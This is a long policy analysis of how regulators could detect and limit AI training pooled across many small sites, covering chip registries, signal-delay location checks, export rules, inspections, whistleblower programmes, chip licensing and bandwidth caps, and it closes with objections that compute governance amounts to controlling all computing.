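Light travels through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about (10 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,000 kilometres of the server. A strict limit would be 1,500 kilometres, because radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than a signal can cover the distance. Each server's limit defines a circle around it, and with several servers the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

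This can be enough for export controls. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away.

Timing a chip's replies to estimate its location is much less useful for deciding whether chips form a cluster. A circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres covers about 3.1 million square kilometres, nearly the area of India. Cables also take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay, so a chip in the next town might take as long to reply as one several hundred kilometres away. The measurement cannot distinguish two sets of chips in one building from two sets in neighbouring cities. It also doesn't show what a chip is computing or which other chips it exchanges data with. The reply only shows where the secret key is, so the method fails if somebody copies the key.

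Rahman expects that if many chips stopped replying at once, the authorities would know that something was wrong. If only a few stopped, it would mean little, since owners switch machines off and hardware breaks.

Rahman also points out that existing chips lack such mechanisms, and that manufacturers cannot add them later unless the chips already have suitable firmware, the basic software built into the hardware. However, a looser form of checking is already in use. NVIDIA said on 30 November that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*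 (2026).

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that NVIDIA will also inspect equipment in person after delivery. NVIDIA has not said what will happen to customers who refuse. Because the cloud company has to install the software, it is better suited to confirming that an honest customer has its chips than to catching a dishonest one. The new requirement does not apply to private owners who rent nothing out.

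Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export (TechRadar, *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The bill would also require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

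The bill is one of the three chip bills due to go into the annual defence package. Eastland says that version requires a mechanism for either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which may allow something weaker than a signal-delay test. In early December the final text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to pass the package. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The bill covers chips sent abroad, so it would not create a record of who holds chips inside the United States.

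### Chips already sold

Tracking chips from the factory misses those that left before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced all but 4.5 million of them to a company. Of those 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. NVIDIA's tool covers roughly half a per cent of the world's leading AI chips.

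A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the chips, or 3 million. It looked only for the largest data centres, so a wider search would find more.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary use at companies that outside researchers have not identified, and nobody suggests that a single group holds them all. A government with access to manufacturers' sales records would start with far fewer chips unaccounted for.

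The limit is still very high compared with the proposed caps. A million chips would make 62,500 sets of 16. If each chip matched an H100 and they all worked together at 40 per cent utilisation, with no losses from pooling, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days. One per cent of the chips would take 10 months to perform the same number.

Some chips have been smuggled out of legal trade, but the existing figures come from investigations and accusations, so they are a poor measure of the total. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, Senator Mike Rounds's office says that reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. Together, those transactions come to at least $800 million, enough to buy around 25,000 H100s at MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16.

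In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. Large, apparently legitimate companies can also come under suspicion. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major NVIDIA customer, helped to supply restricted chips to China. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

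A registry could make new smuggling harder, because the last registered owner would have to explain where the chips went, but it would not recover chips that have already been smuggled.

Rahman notes that training methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can combine different kinds of chip, so someone could add old, unregistered chips to newer registered ones and exceed a threshold without the regulator knowing. He expects this gap to last as long as the existing chips remain useful. That might be only a few years if chips keep improving quickly, because newer chips do the same work with less electricity. But an international agreement that slowed chip development would keep the old ones competitive for longer.

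Consumer hardware is even harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards out of their analysis, and most of the tracking schemes they discuss cover only specialised AI chips. A registry without gaming cards would miss pools like the one that trained Pluralis-8B, but adding them would mean covering millions of people who bought one to play games.

### Which controls survive a lower cap

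Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. For each task they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the cluster size below which a method stops working.

Monitored sites are the easiest case because inspectors can check every chip with cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared jobs, and can have the electricity cut off if doubts remain. A lower cap brings more sites under monitoring and costs more money, but does not make each chip harder to inspect.

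Tracking new chips remains possible as the cap falls, because inspectors follow each chip individually from the factory. Bans on transfers outside the monitored system remain largely effective for the same reason. A lower cap makes it easier to steal enough chips in transit for a violation, but Koopmanschap and Barten found no particular cap size at which tracking breaks down.

The agreement would restrict the sale of chipmaking equipment and stop production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. Nobody can secretly build a factory for the most advanced chips today, since it would be too large and complex. These controls would weaken if less powerful chips became enough for a dangerous model, because a secret factory would then be more realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect the search for hidden computing sites to fail first, because even that factory would be bigger than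 the sites investigators were already struggling to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect regulators to have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Pooling makes their main finding more pressing because it shrinks the sites even if the threshold stays the same, though they mention pooling only briefly, as a trend for later research. A search for hidden sites that works at a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents when the chips are in one place might fail when they are spread across several.

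They conclude that a system unable to find hidden sites would monitor only the computing that people chose to show. They still recommend continuing work on the other two tasks, partly because progress on detection may be harder. That seems right for pooling too, because investigators won't later have to look for chips that go to known owners.

### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that may be breaking the rules. Inspectors can examine the machines, records and network connections, and interview staff, to find out whether a small set of chips belongs to a larger operation, which satellite images and registries don't establish. Rahman argues that finding a single site could expose the whole network.

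Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time. A training run using Decoupled DiLoCo can continue after losing part of its hardware, so closing one site might only warn the people at the others.

He cites US and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities as a precedent, which he says took place 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. But 18 was the most inspections the New START treaty allowed each country in a year, and they stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They also took place at facilities that the other side had declared, so they show that rival powers will let inspectors into extremely sensitive places, but not that inspectors can find undeclared sites.

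The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match, because a member may demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. But no member used this right in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have been reluctant to make an accusation that could prove wrong, and they would face the same risk with a suspected computing site.

Inspectors also need to know where to go. There are at least 10,000 data centres above 100 kilowatts, so a team making 1,000 visits a year would need at least a decade to see each one once. A set of 16 chips draws less than 100 kilowatts, so it could also be in a smaller site that this count leaves out. Inspections therefore depend heavily on leads from chip records, financial investigations or informants.

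### Rewards for whistleblowers

Somebody has to buy the hardware for a pool, install it, pay the bills and repair it. Rahman argues that running hundreds or thousands of sites takes many more people than running one data centre, and that any of those people could report the operation.

The more people know about an illegal run, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n people. That is about 10 per cent for 10 people, 63 per cent for 100 and 95 per cent for 300.

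Real people do not decide independently, and some would know only that they were looking after a few computers. The argument also depends on the size of the operation. Rahman is considering an attempt to match the leading companies, but ten sets of 16 chips could cross the threshold for the general ban in MIRI's draft in about six months, and a few friends might be able to run them. Whistleblowing is therefore more promising against very large illegal runs than against the smallest ones that a strict agreement would ban.

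Anyone, including an investigator, could join the open network that trained Covenant-72B, so the authorities would not have needed an informant to learn that the run existed.

Rahman models the financial incentives on the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays people 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information and protects them from retaliation. The programme has helped produce more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief* on a bill that would copy it for chip exports.

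That bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would offer the same share of collected fines to people who report export control violations to BIS. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure reporting system and would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for making a lawful report. People on a terrorism or sanctions list and federal employees reporting as part of their job would be ineligible for a reward.

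The Senate-passed version of U.S. Congress' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) is dated 20 May 2026. The bill was pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), a page by a law firm that represents whistleblowers. It is not among the three chip bills that Eastland lists as part of the defence package. It faces the same end-of-Congress deadline as the Remote Access Security Act.

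Even if the bill passes, it will reward reports of illegal exports, not of illegal training. It would not cover an American company that bought its chips legally and used them in a banned pool. Rahman wants a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs. One problem with copying the SEC is that it pays rewards out of fines. Unlike a bank, a small group that has spent all its money on chips may have nothing left to pay a large fine, so the government might need to offer fixed rewards instead.

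Financial investigators could also uncover a pool without an informant. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a dispersed run on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $441 million if each site stayed under MIRI's cap. A private company could hardly spend that much unnoticed, though a single purchase of $500,000 would attract far less attention. Investigators could audit suspicious chip purchases much as they already look for split bank deposits.

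### How the measures compare

Rahman rates how effective each measure would be, if implemented, against private groups and against states. "Burden" in the table means the burden on people who are not pooling hardware.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programme | High | Low | Very low |
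| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are Rahman's own judgements, made without a scoring method or field tests. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft agreement relies on several of the same measures. The high rating for registries assumes that most AI chips have location verification from the day they are made, which is far from true today. The low rating for whistleblowing against states is easier to defend, because a programme run by one country can offer little protection to an insider in another.

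*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to get past the others. One layer uses security features inside the chips, and two use different kinds of monitoring device attached to them. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and conventional intelligence work.

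The equipment works only on chips that inspectors can reach or that already contain the necessary features. Finding a pool built from undeclared older hardware would depend almost entirely on the layers that rely on people. This is less of a problem for Baker and colleagues' plan than for a cap of 16 chips, because they were mainly concerned with large-scale AI development, where the authorities would know about most of the hardware.

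Other plans also focus more on known chips than on missing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the one by Baker and colleagues. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six include challenge inspections, and five include protection for whistleblowers, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips.

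## Limiting the connections between chips and between sites

Registries, inspections and informants help a regulator find chips that are working together. A government could also try to slow the exchange of data between chips until working together is no longer worthwhile. It could limit the links between chips, the network that joins machines in a building, or the internet connections between sites.

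These connections vary widely in speed. Export rules state chip link speeds in gigabytes per second, while network engineers use gigabits per second, so the table gives all speeds in gigabits per second (8 gigabits make a gigabyte). The last column shows how long it takes to send 2 gigabytes, the size of one participant's update in Covenant-72B.

| Level | Example | Gbit/s | Time to send 2 gigabytes |
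|---|---|---|---|
| Between chips | US export limit of October 2022 | 4,800 | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Between machines | Networking condition in Biden's order | 100 | 0.16 seconds |
| Between machines | MIRI's test for linked hardware | 25 | 0.6 seconds |
| Between approved groups of chips | "Fixed set" proposal | 8 | 2 seconds |
| Between sites | Average US home upload | 0.057 | 4.7 minutes |
| Between sites | A cap of 10 Mbit/s | 0.01 | 27 minutes |

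Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, so only the speeds in the last two rows would have delayed them noticeably. The figure for Biden's order comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Rahman's higher figure of 300 Gbit/s probably comes from the proposed rule for implementing the order.

### The export rule of October 2022

The United States has already tried limiting chip-to-chip links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which the agency said was using them for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. The agency would refuse most licence applications by default.

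The restriction applied to chips that could move a total of 600 gigabytes or more per second through their inputs and outputs, not counting traffic to memory, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). A chip also had to exceed a limit on computing performance, so a manufacturer could avoid the restriction by slowing the chip's links without reducing its computing speed.

NVIDIA sold the A800 and H800 in China, which were versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s. The slower links made the engineering harder, but V3 still competed with leading American models.

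The same rule contained a better-drafted test for less powerful chips. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* says the test covered chips that exceeded either 8 trillion operations per second or 150 gigabytes per second, so slowing the links alone would not have exempted a fast chip. However, this test triggered only the much narrower anti-terrorism controls. Rahman's memory limit for clusters is also an either/or test.

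A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test for advanced chips and dropped the link-speed criterion. The agency told commenters that it wanted to simplify the calculations. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, describes the changes as a tightening to address perceived shortcomings, and the chips with slower links were an obvious one.

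NVIDIA then designed the H20 for China, this time reducing the computing speed. The think tank IFP argues in *The H20 Problem* that buyers were likely to combine these chips into supercomputers, although NVIDIA had optimised them for inference. It says that Tencent had already installed some in a facility used to train a large model, very likely in breach of a separate US restriction on supplying supercomputers. If so, the limit on each chip did little to stop Tencent from combining many of them.

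The supercomputer restriction does not cover computers pooled over long distances. In 2023, a commenter asked BIS what it meant by "closely coupled" computing cores. The agency replied that supercomputers typically have thousands of cores in the same location, joined by a high-speed network, and that computers connected over the internet at long distance would not meet the definition. But its November 2026 rule on remote access counts linked data centres together.

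Link speed is still part of export policy. In August 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) listed it among four measures that BIS already used to control AI chips. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences for some chips bound for China case by case. These chips must have a total processing performance below 21,000, compared with 15,824 for an H100, and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026). Exporters must also state the chip's interconnect bandwidth (Mayer Brown, 2026), but there is no comparable limit on it.

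### Fixed sets of chips

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND described two mechanisms that would work inside the chip. One of them, the "fixed set", would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with an approved group of chips, called a pod. Samar Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, discusses the fixed set in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

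Before communicating with another chip at full speed, a chip would have to check that the other chip belonged to its pod. If the check failed, the chip would keep working but hold the connection to a low speed, which makes the proposal milder than a switch that turns the chip off.

The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests selling chips in fixed sets as a way to enforce export conditions. Someone would have to approve the sets in advance, so the manufacturer would presumably register each one before delivery, under export agency rules on maximum size. Because chips break, the owner would also need a way to get replacements approved.

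The H100 already has fast links between chips in a group, but nothing in it enforces a slower speed for links outside the group. Manufacturers would have to design that restriction into new chips, along with a secure way for chips to identify one another. Ansari gives on-chip networking limits his lowest readiness rating, "speculative", though he thinks limits on cluster size that use external network equipment could be available sooner. He found no quantitative study of what speed limit would prevent the training of a leading model without affecting legitimate scientific computing.

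The proposals do not support Rahman's claim that a fixed set would directly block the communication that DiLoCo depends on. Ansari cites a limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod, an idea from a BIS request for comment. That is 8 Gbit/s, or 80 times the internet speed in Rahman's main scenarios. Streaming DiLoCo kept its simulated chips busy at 1 to 5 Gbit/s, and Covenant-72B's participants used much slower connections.

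Rahman's own simulator also contradicts the claim. It estimates that the hardware for a pooled run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $12.9 million if each site had a 1 Gbit/s connection, an eighth of the proposed speed limit. At 100 Mbit/s the cost would be $30.7 million, which he describes as about three times the cost of using one data centre. One data centre would therefore cost roughly $10 million, so pooling at 1 Gbit/s would add only about a quarter to the cost.

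A much lower limit would interfere with ordinary work. At 10 Mbit/s, a chip would need almost four and a half hours to load a 20-gigabyte model. The designers could exempt traffic between a chip and its own server, but data sent between chips at different sites passes through servers and internet equipment that the chips do not control. A rule that covered only direct links between chips would therefore leave this slower route open.

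A fixed set could still stop someone from buying many small groups of chips and joining them into one fast cluster. To train across the groups, the buyer would have to use low-communication training and accept some loss of efficiency. Combining a fixed set with a limit on the memory in each pod would make large models harder to train, but pooling would still be possible.

### Licences that expire

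Kulp and colleagues' other mechanism, offline licensing, would apply whatever the speed of a chip's connections. Each chip would need a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically:

1. The owner asks the regulator for a licence for a particular chip.
2. The regulator checks the owner and signs the licence with a secret cryptographic key.
3. The chip verifies the signature and checks that the licence is current.
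4. The chip works normally until the licence runs out. In some versions, the licence also limits how many operations it may perform.
5. Without a new licence, the chip slows down or stops.

"Offline" means that the chip does not need a permanent connection to the regulator, because the owner can load the licence onto it. In the RAND version, as Ansari describes it, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1 per cent of its performance. Matching 16 licensed H100s would take 1,600 with expired licences, so pooling would be an expensive way around the restriction. Intel already sells a product, Intel On Demand, that unlocks features of its processors in a similar way.

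A basic version might not need new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding offline licensing through a firmware update. It estimates that existing chips could support this within a year if they have three fairly common security features: rejecting firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, blocking a return to older versions, and keeping a small amount of data secure when the power is off.

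That estimate covers the technology, not getting the update onto chips already in private hands. An owner who expects to lose access has a strong reason to refuse the update. The regulator could require the feature in new chips, or allow later updates and repairs only for chips that have it, but older chips might keep working without those updates or repairs.

The more secure designs would take longer. One puts thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that stops when its allowance of computing runs out. At 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks this number of transistors looks tight once engineers add protection against physical attacks.

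A different design, FlexHEG, would place a separate processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure to monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. One processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but if it failed, the whole control would fail. Nobody has published measurements of how much such a processor would slow the chip. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some variant is technically feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules they can enforce.

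Licensing would work especially well alongside a registry, because chips missing from the registry would become nearly useless once their current licences expired, even if nobody found them.

Like a registry, though, licensing would not show whether chips were training one model together. Suppose every small owner automatically received a monthly allowance of 10²¹ operations for each chip. An H100 performs about that many in a month at 40 per cent utilisation, so the limit would hardly affect ordinary users. But 1,000 H100s could together perform 10²⁴ operations in a month, reaching the threshold for the general ban in MIRI's draft without any owner exceeding the allowance. To prevent this, the regulator would have to approve particular jobs or find out which owners were working together.

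Whoever holds the signing key could also disable chips in other countries. Ansari considers this political problem the main objection to remote disablement. Some proposals would require approval from several governments, but nobody has worked out in detail how the governments would decide or what would happen if one failed to respond.

Chip companies have little commercial reason to build these features unless a government gives them one. CNAS recommends exempting chips with approved security and governance features from new export restrictions. It also wants US research agencies to fund the technology. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses offline licensing as a future possibility, along with location verification, which could help honest chip owners show they had complied with export rules.

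### Slowing or watching the internet

A government could instead limit the internet connections between sites. Rahman used his simulator to estimate the cheapest hardware for a pooled run of 10²⁵ FLOP at different connection speeds, assuming every site stayed below the cap of 16 H100-equivalents.

| Connection at each site | Hardware cost | Compared with 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | $12.9 million | 0.4 times |
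| 300 Mbit/s | $18.6 million | 0.6 times |
| 100 Mbit/s | $30.7 million | 1 |
| US average (310 Mbit/s down, 57 up) | $30.7 million | 1 |
| Chinese average (207 Mbit/s down, 47 up) | $34.3 million | 1.1 times |
| 30 Mbit/s | $118.6 million | 3.9 times |
| 10 Mbit/s | $2.79 billion | 91 times |

The averages are from April 2026. Delay matters much less than speed, because sending an update takes far longer than a signal's round trip.

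The cost of pooling computing power across sites rises steeply only if connections are capped below ordinary home speeds. A cap of 10 Mbit/s would be less than a fifth of the average US upload speed and about 3 per cent of the average download speed. A cap high enough to leave typical American homes unaffected would raise the cost only to about three times that of using a single data centre.

The 91-fold increase comes from comparing models of different quality. At 10 Mbit/s, the simulator divides the model differently and produces a better one, equivalent to an efficient run of 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a single data centre. The model trained at 100 Mbit/s is equivalent to a run of 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cost difference for models of equal quality would be smaller. Rahman also writes that DiLoCo remains workable on slower connections if participants exchange less data, which suggests that a cap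 might become less effective as training methods improve.

Rahman does not recommend bandwidth caps. He rates them as highly effective against private groups but weak against states, and he rates their burden on everyone else as extreme. His high rating against private groups assumes that a government has managed to impose the cap. He thinks a government could not, because a fast connection costs very little compared with the hundreds of thousands of dollars of chips at a site, and there are too many internet customers to check.

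A cap could apply only to registered AI sites. That would spare households but add little, because inspectors can already visit those sites and examine what their chips are doing. It would not affect unregistered chips in a building with an ordinary connection, where a limit on pooling is hardest to enforce.

The alternative to limiting connections is to monitor their traffic for signs of training. Rahman rates monitoring by internet providers as very weak against both private groups and states, because encryption hides the traffic's contents and pooled training can use as little traffic as an ordinary household. He rates the burden of monitoring as medium and calls for more research before anyone relies on it.

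### Which mechanisms exist

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on computing hardware. Ansari drew the ratings from published research and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The table groups the mechanisms most relevant to pooling and also shows what happens when the hardware has many owners.

| Readiness | Mechanisms | With many separate owners |
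|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud records and access controls | Each company sees and controls only its own share |
| Deployable now | Physical inspections | Possible, but there are more sites to find and visit |
| Deployable now | Export controls | Mostly unaffected, because they apply before chips are linked |
| Near-term | Chip registries and location checks by signal delay | Still work for each covered chip, but do not show which ones work together |
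| Needs research | Counting operations inside the chip | Each chip can count its own work, but someone has to add the counts |
| Needs research | Hardware off-switches | Can stop each equipped chip, but someone has to decide which ones |
| Speculative | Networking limits built into chips | Slow connections may be enough for training |

"Deployable now" includes working prototypes as well as products already on the market. Near-term mechanisms still need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms in the research group are technically plausible but have no working prototype, and there is no clear way to build the speculative ones.

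Parts of some mechanisms already exist. The H100, for example, contains counters that record operations and data traffic. NVIDIA included them to help engineers diagnose problems, and the chip's firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them weak evidence against an owner who wants to cheat. A secure counter would need further protection. He cites one estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

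The H100 also has some support for confidential computing, the technique for proving facts about a private job. Ansari reports that the available versions do not support jobs spread over several GPUs, though NVIDIA has suggested that its next generation will. A large training run uses thousands of chips, so proving what one of them did would not be enough. The chip's existing protections also offer little defence against someone who opens it.

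Software that identifies training from power use and chip activity has done well when users were not trying to hide what they were running. Classifiers reached 95 per cent accuracy on ten types of model in data from a supercomputing centre at MIT. Nobody has systematically tested them on disguised jobs, and accuracy falls when a training run is spread over several providers.

Proof of training would let an inspector check a developer's account of a training run. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals and record which data it used, and the inspector would repeat selected parts to see whether the results matched. The method assumes that someone can supply a complete record. In a pool like Pluralis-8B, where each contributor worked on only part of the model, the inspector would need records from many people or from the company that coordinated them.

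Dispersal has one advantage for the regulator, which is that attacking the security of an individual chip takes specialised equipment and has to be repeated for every chip. Ansari thinks this would be uneconomic across thousands of chips even for a government, and a loose group of volunteers would find it harder still. The advantage disappears if the chips share a software flaw that all the owners can exploit. He concludes that governance hardware should be built to leave evidence of tampering, since no design can resist every attack.

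Ansari's second taxonomy, *Beyond Training*, covers the running of finished models. Fifteen of its 20 mechanisms have some technical basis in commercial use, but companies have not necessarily built complete systems of regulation. Ansari assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that users have limited ability to interfere. He rates none of the mechanisms as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

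A second person independently rated 7 of the 20 mechanisms, agreed with the first rater on 5, and was one step more cautious about the other 2. This is only a limited check on the first rater's judgement, because the sample is small and the ratings cover how ready the mechanisms are, not how well they would withstand an attack.

Mechanisms that depend on a service provider weaken when people run a model on their own hardware, because a cloud company has no control over someone who has downloaded the model. Further training can also remove safeguards built into the model. Controls outside the model can still work after such training, as long as a platform handles the requests. In a network like Petals, the volunteers' own machines handle them instead.

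Training thresholds would not cover such a network anyway, because they do not count inference. Ansari illustrates this with a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that matches one trained with 10²⁶ by making repeated attempts at each problem. Members of a pool could therefore download a model below the threshold and use their combined hardware to get better answers from it, without further training for a regulator to detect.

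## Objections from general-purpose computing, surveillance and lost benefits

The controls described so far depend on distinguishing AI hardware, or AI work, from ordinary computing. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in "It's just distributed computing", a 2025 article in *Telecommunications Policy*, that nobody can govern AI without controlling computing in general. If he is right, the problem is especially serious for limits on pooling, because pooling is distributed computing.

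### Mueller's argument

Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, had already set out most of the premises, and the 2025 article, which The Living Library summarises, supports them with three short case studies. The argument runs like this:

1. "Artificial intelligence" is a label for many different applications of machine learning, not the name of one technology.
2. All of these applications depend on computing devices, networks, data and software. AI improved because all four improved.
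3. Large-scale machine learning has existed since the rise of the internet, and it raised the same policy problems then as now.
4. No clear line therefore separates AI from the rest of computing, and anyone who wants to govern what AI can do has to govern devices, networks, data and software together.
5. Nearly everything people do with computers uses those four elements, so governing AI means "total control of distributed computing".

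Mueller matches five recent proposals for governing AI to the four elements and concludes that any real attempt to control AI capabilities requires controlling all four. That would mean comprehensive rules on data, controls on making and selling chips, internet governance, and regulation of cloud companies and software. He expects these measures to harm freedom of expression, competition and people's ability to try out new uses of computers. He adds that no single state has authority over the whole system.

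### Does a limit on AI chips reach all computing?

Most of this is hard to dispute as a description of how AI works, but the conclusion is less certain. If AI needs all four elements, restricting one of them might be enough. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium without also controlling steel and electricity. Supporters of compute governance see chips the same way, as the one ingredient that is physical, expensive and made by a few firms.

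In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of MIRI's draft with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) add that AI chips are easy to recognise. The factories that make them also make phone chips, but inspectors could identify the AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

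Controlling one element works only if the others cannot replace it, and in AI they partly can. Better software reduces the number of chips a model needs, and low-communication training reduces the need for fast links. MIRI's drafters respond by restricting both as well, so their text covers all four of Mueller's elements.

| Element | Control in MIRI's draft | What else it could affect |
|---|---|---|
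| Devices | Clusters above the cap must be in declared facilities. Sales to non-member countries of any chip made on a 28-nanometre process or better need authorisation | The supply of ordinary processors for phones and laptops in those countries |
| Networks | Linked hardware counts together. The technical body may limit speed and delay between chips at declared sites | Scientific computing on the same machines |
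| Data | Inspectors review the training data for runs above 10²² FLOP | Medical records and trade secrets |
| Software | Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only approved techniques, and research on better training methods is restricted | University research and open-source projects |

Scher and colleagues also accept that their definition of AI may be too broad, and want to refine it to clearly exclude things like spellcheckers.

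This draft is therefore about as broad as Mueller predicted. But "total control" is an exaggeration, because the thresholds exempt most computing. Someone with a gaming computer, or a company with a website and a customer database, would have nothing to report.

How long that would last depends on the cap, which would have to keep falling as training methods improved. Based on MIRI's estimate of what home computers can do, the cap would fall from 16 H100-equivalents to the power of a single ordinary PC in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years if methods became three times as efficient every year, or in 10 to 12 years if they improved by only 50 per cent a year.

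A single discovery could also shorten the schedule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computing needed 7.2-fold. An advance of that size would reduce a cap of 16 to about 2.

They acknowledge that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They do not know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be morally undesirable to try. They treat this as a reason to restrict research, whereas Mueller, who reaches a similar conclusion, treats it as a reason to regulate something else.

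Pooling raises the problem sooner because it can use ordinary consumer hardware. Pluralis-8B was trained mostly on consumer GPUs, so a rule that covers such pools already applies to hardware that people buy for games. Few companies design gaming cards, as with AI chips, but a concentrated supply chain is little help once the cards are in people's homes. The reply that AI chips are specialised is convincing for clusters of thousands of data-centre chips, much weaker for clusters of 16, and does not hold for pools of gaming cards.

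### The comparison with encryption

According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), the US government classified encryption, another general-purpose technology, as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians to preserve its own ability to spy. The security engineer Muffett, in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, sees the same thinking in compute governance and expects laws that limit how much computing power people may have at home.

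The US government used the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a set of export rules, to restrict private work on cryptography until 1996. Muffett cites the rules as a warning, while Scher and colleagues cite them as a precedent for controlling AI research.

The comparison with encryption fits limits on research better than limits on chips. People could copy encryption freely because it was mathematics and software, whereas chips have to be made in a factory. Training methods can be copied as easily as encryption, and MIRI's draft would restrict research on decentralised ones. It is unclear whether such restrictions would be constitutional in the United States. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the principle.

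### Rules for applications

Mueller would regulate specific applications of machine learning instead. A program that decides who gets a loan would have to obey lending law, for example, and a driverless car would have to meet road safety rules. These rules would apply whether the developer had trained the software in one data centre or on a thousand home computers, so regulators would not need to limit pooling.

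Supporters of limits worry about harm that comes before any application. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everything people do with it, which is more invasive than controlling training. They doubt that societies could just adapt, because some harmful uses, possibly including biological weapons, may be much cheaper than the defences against them.

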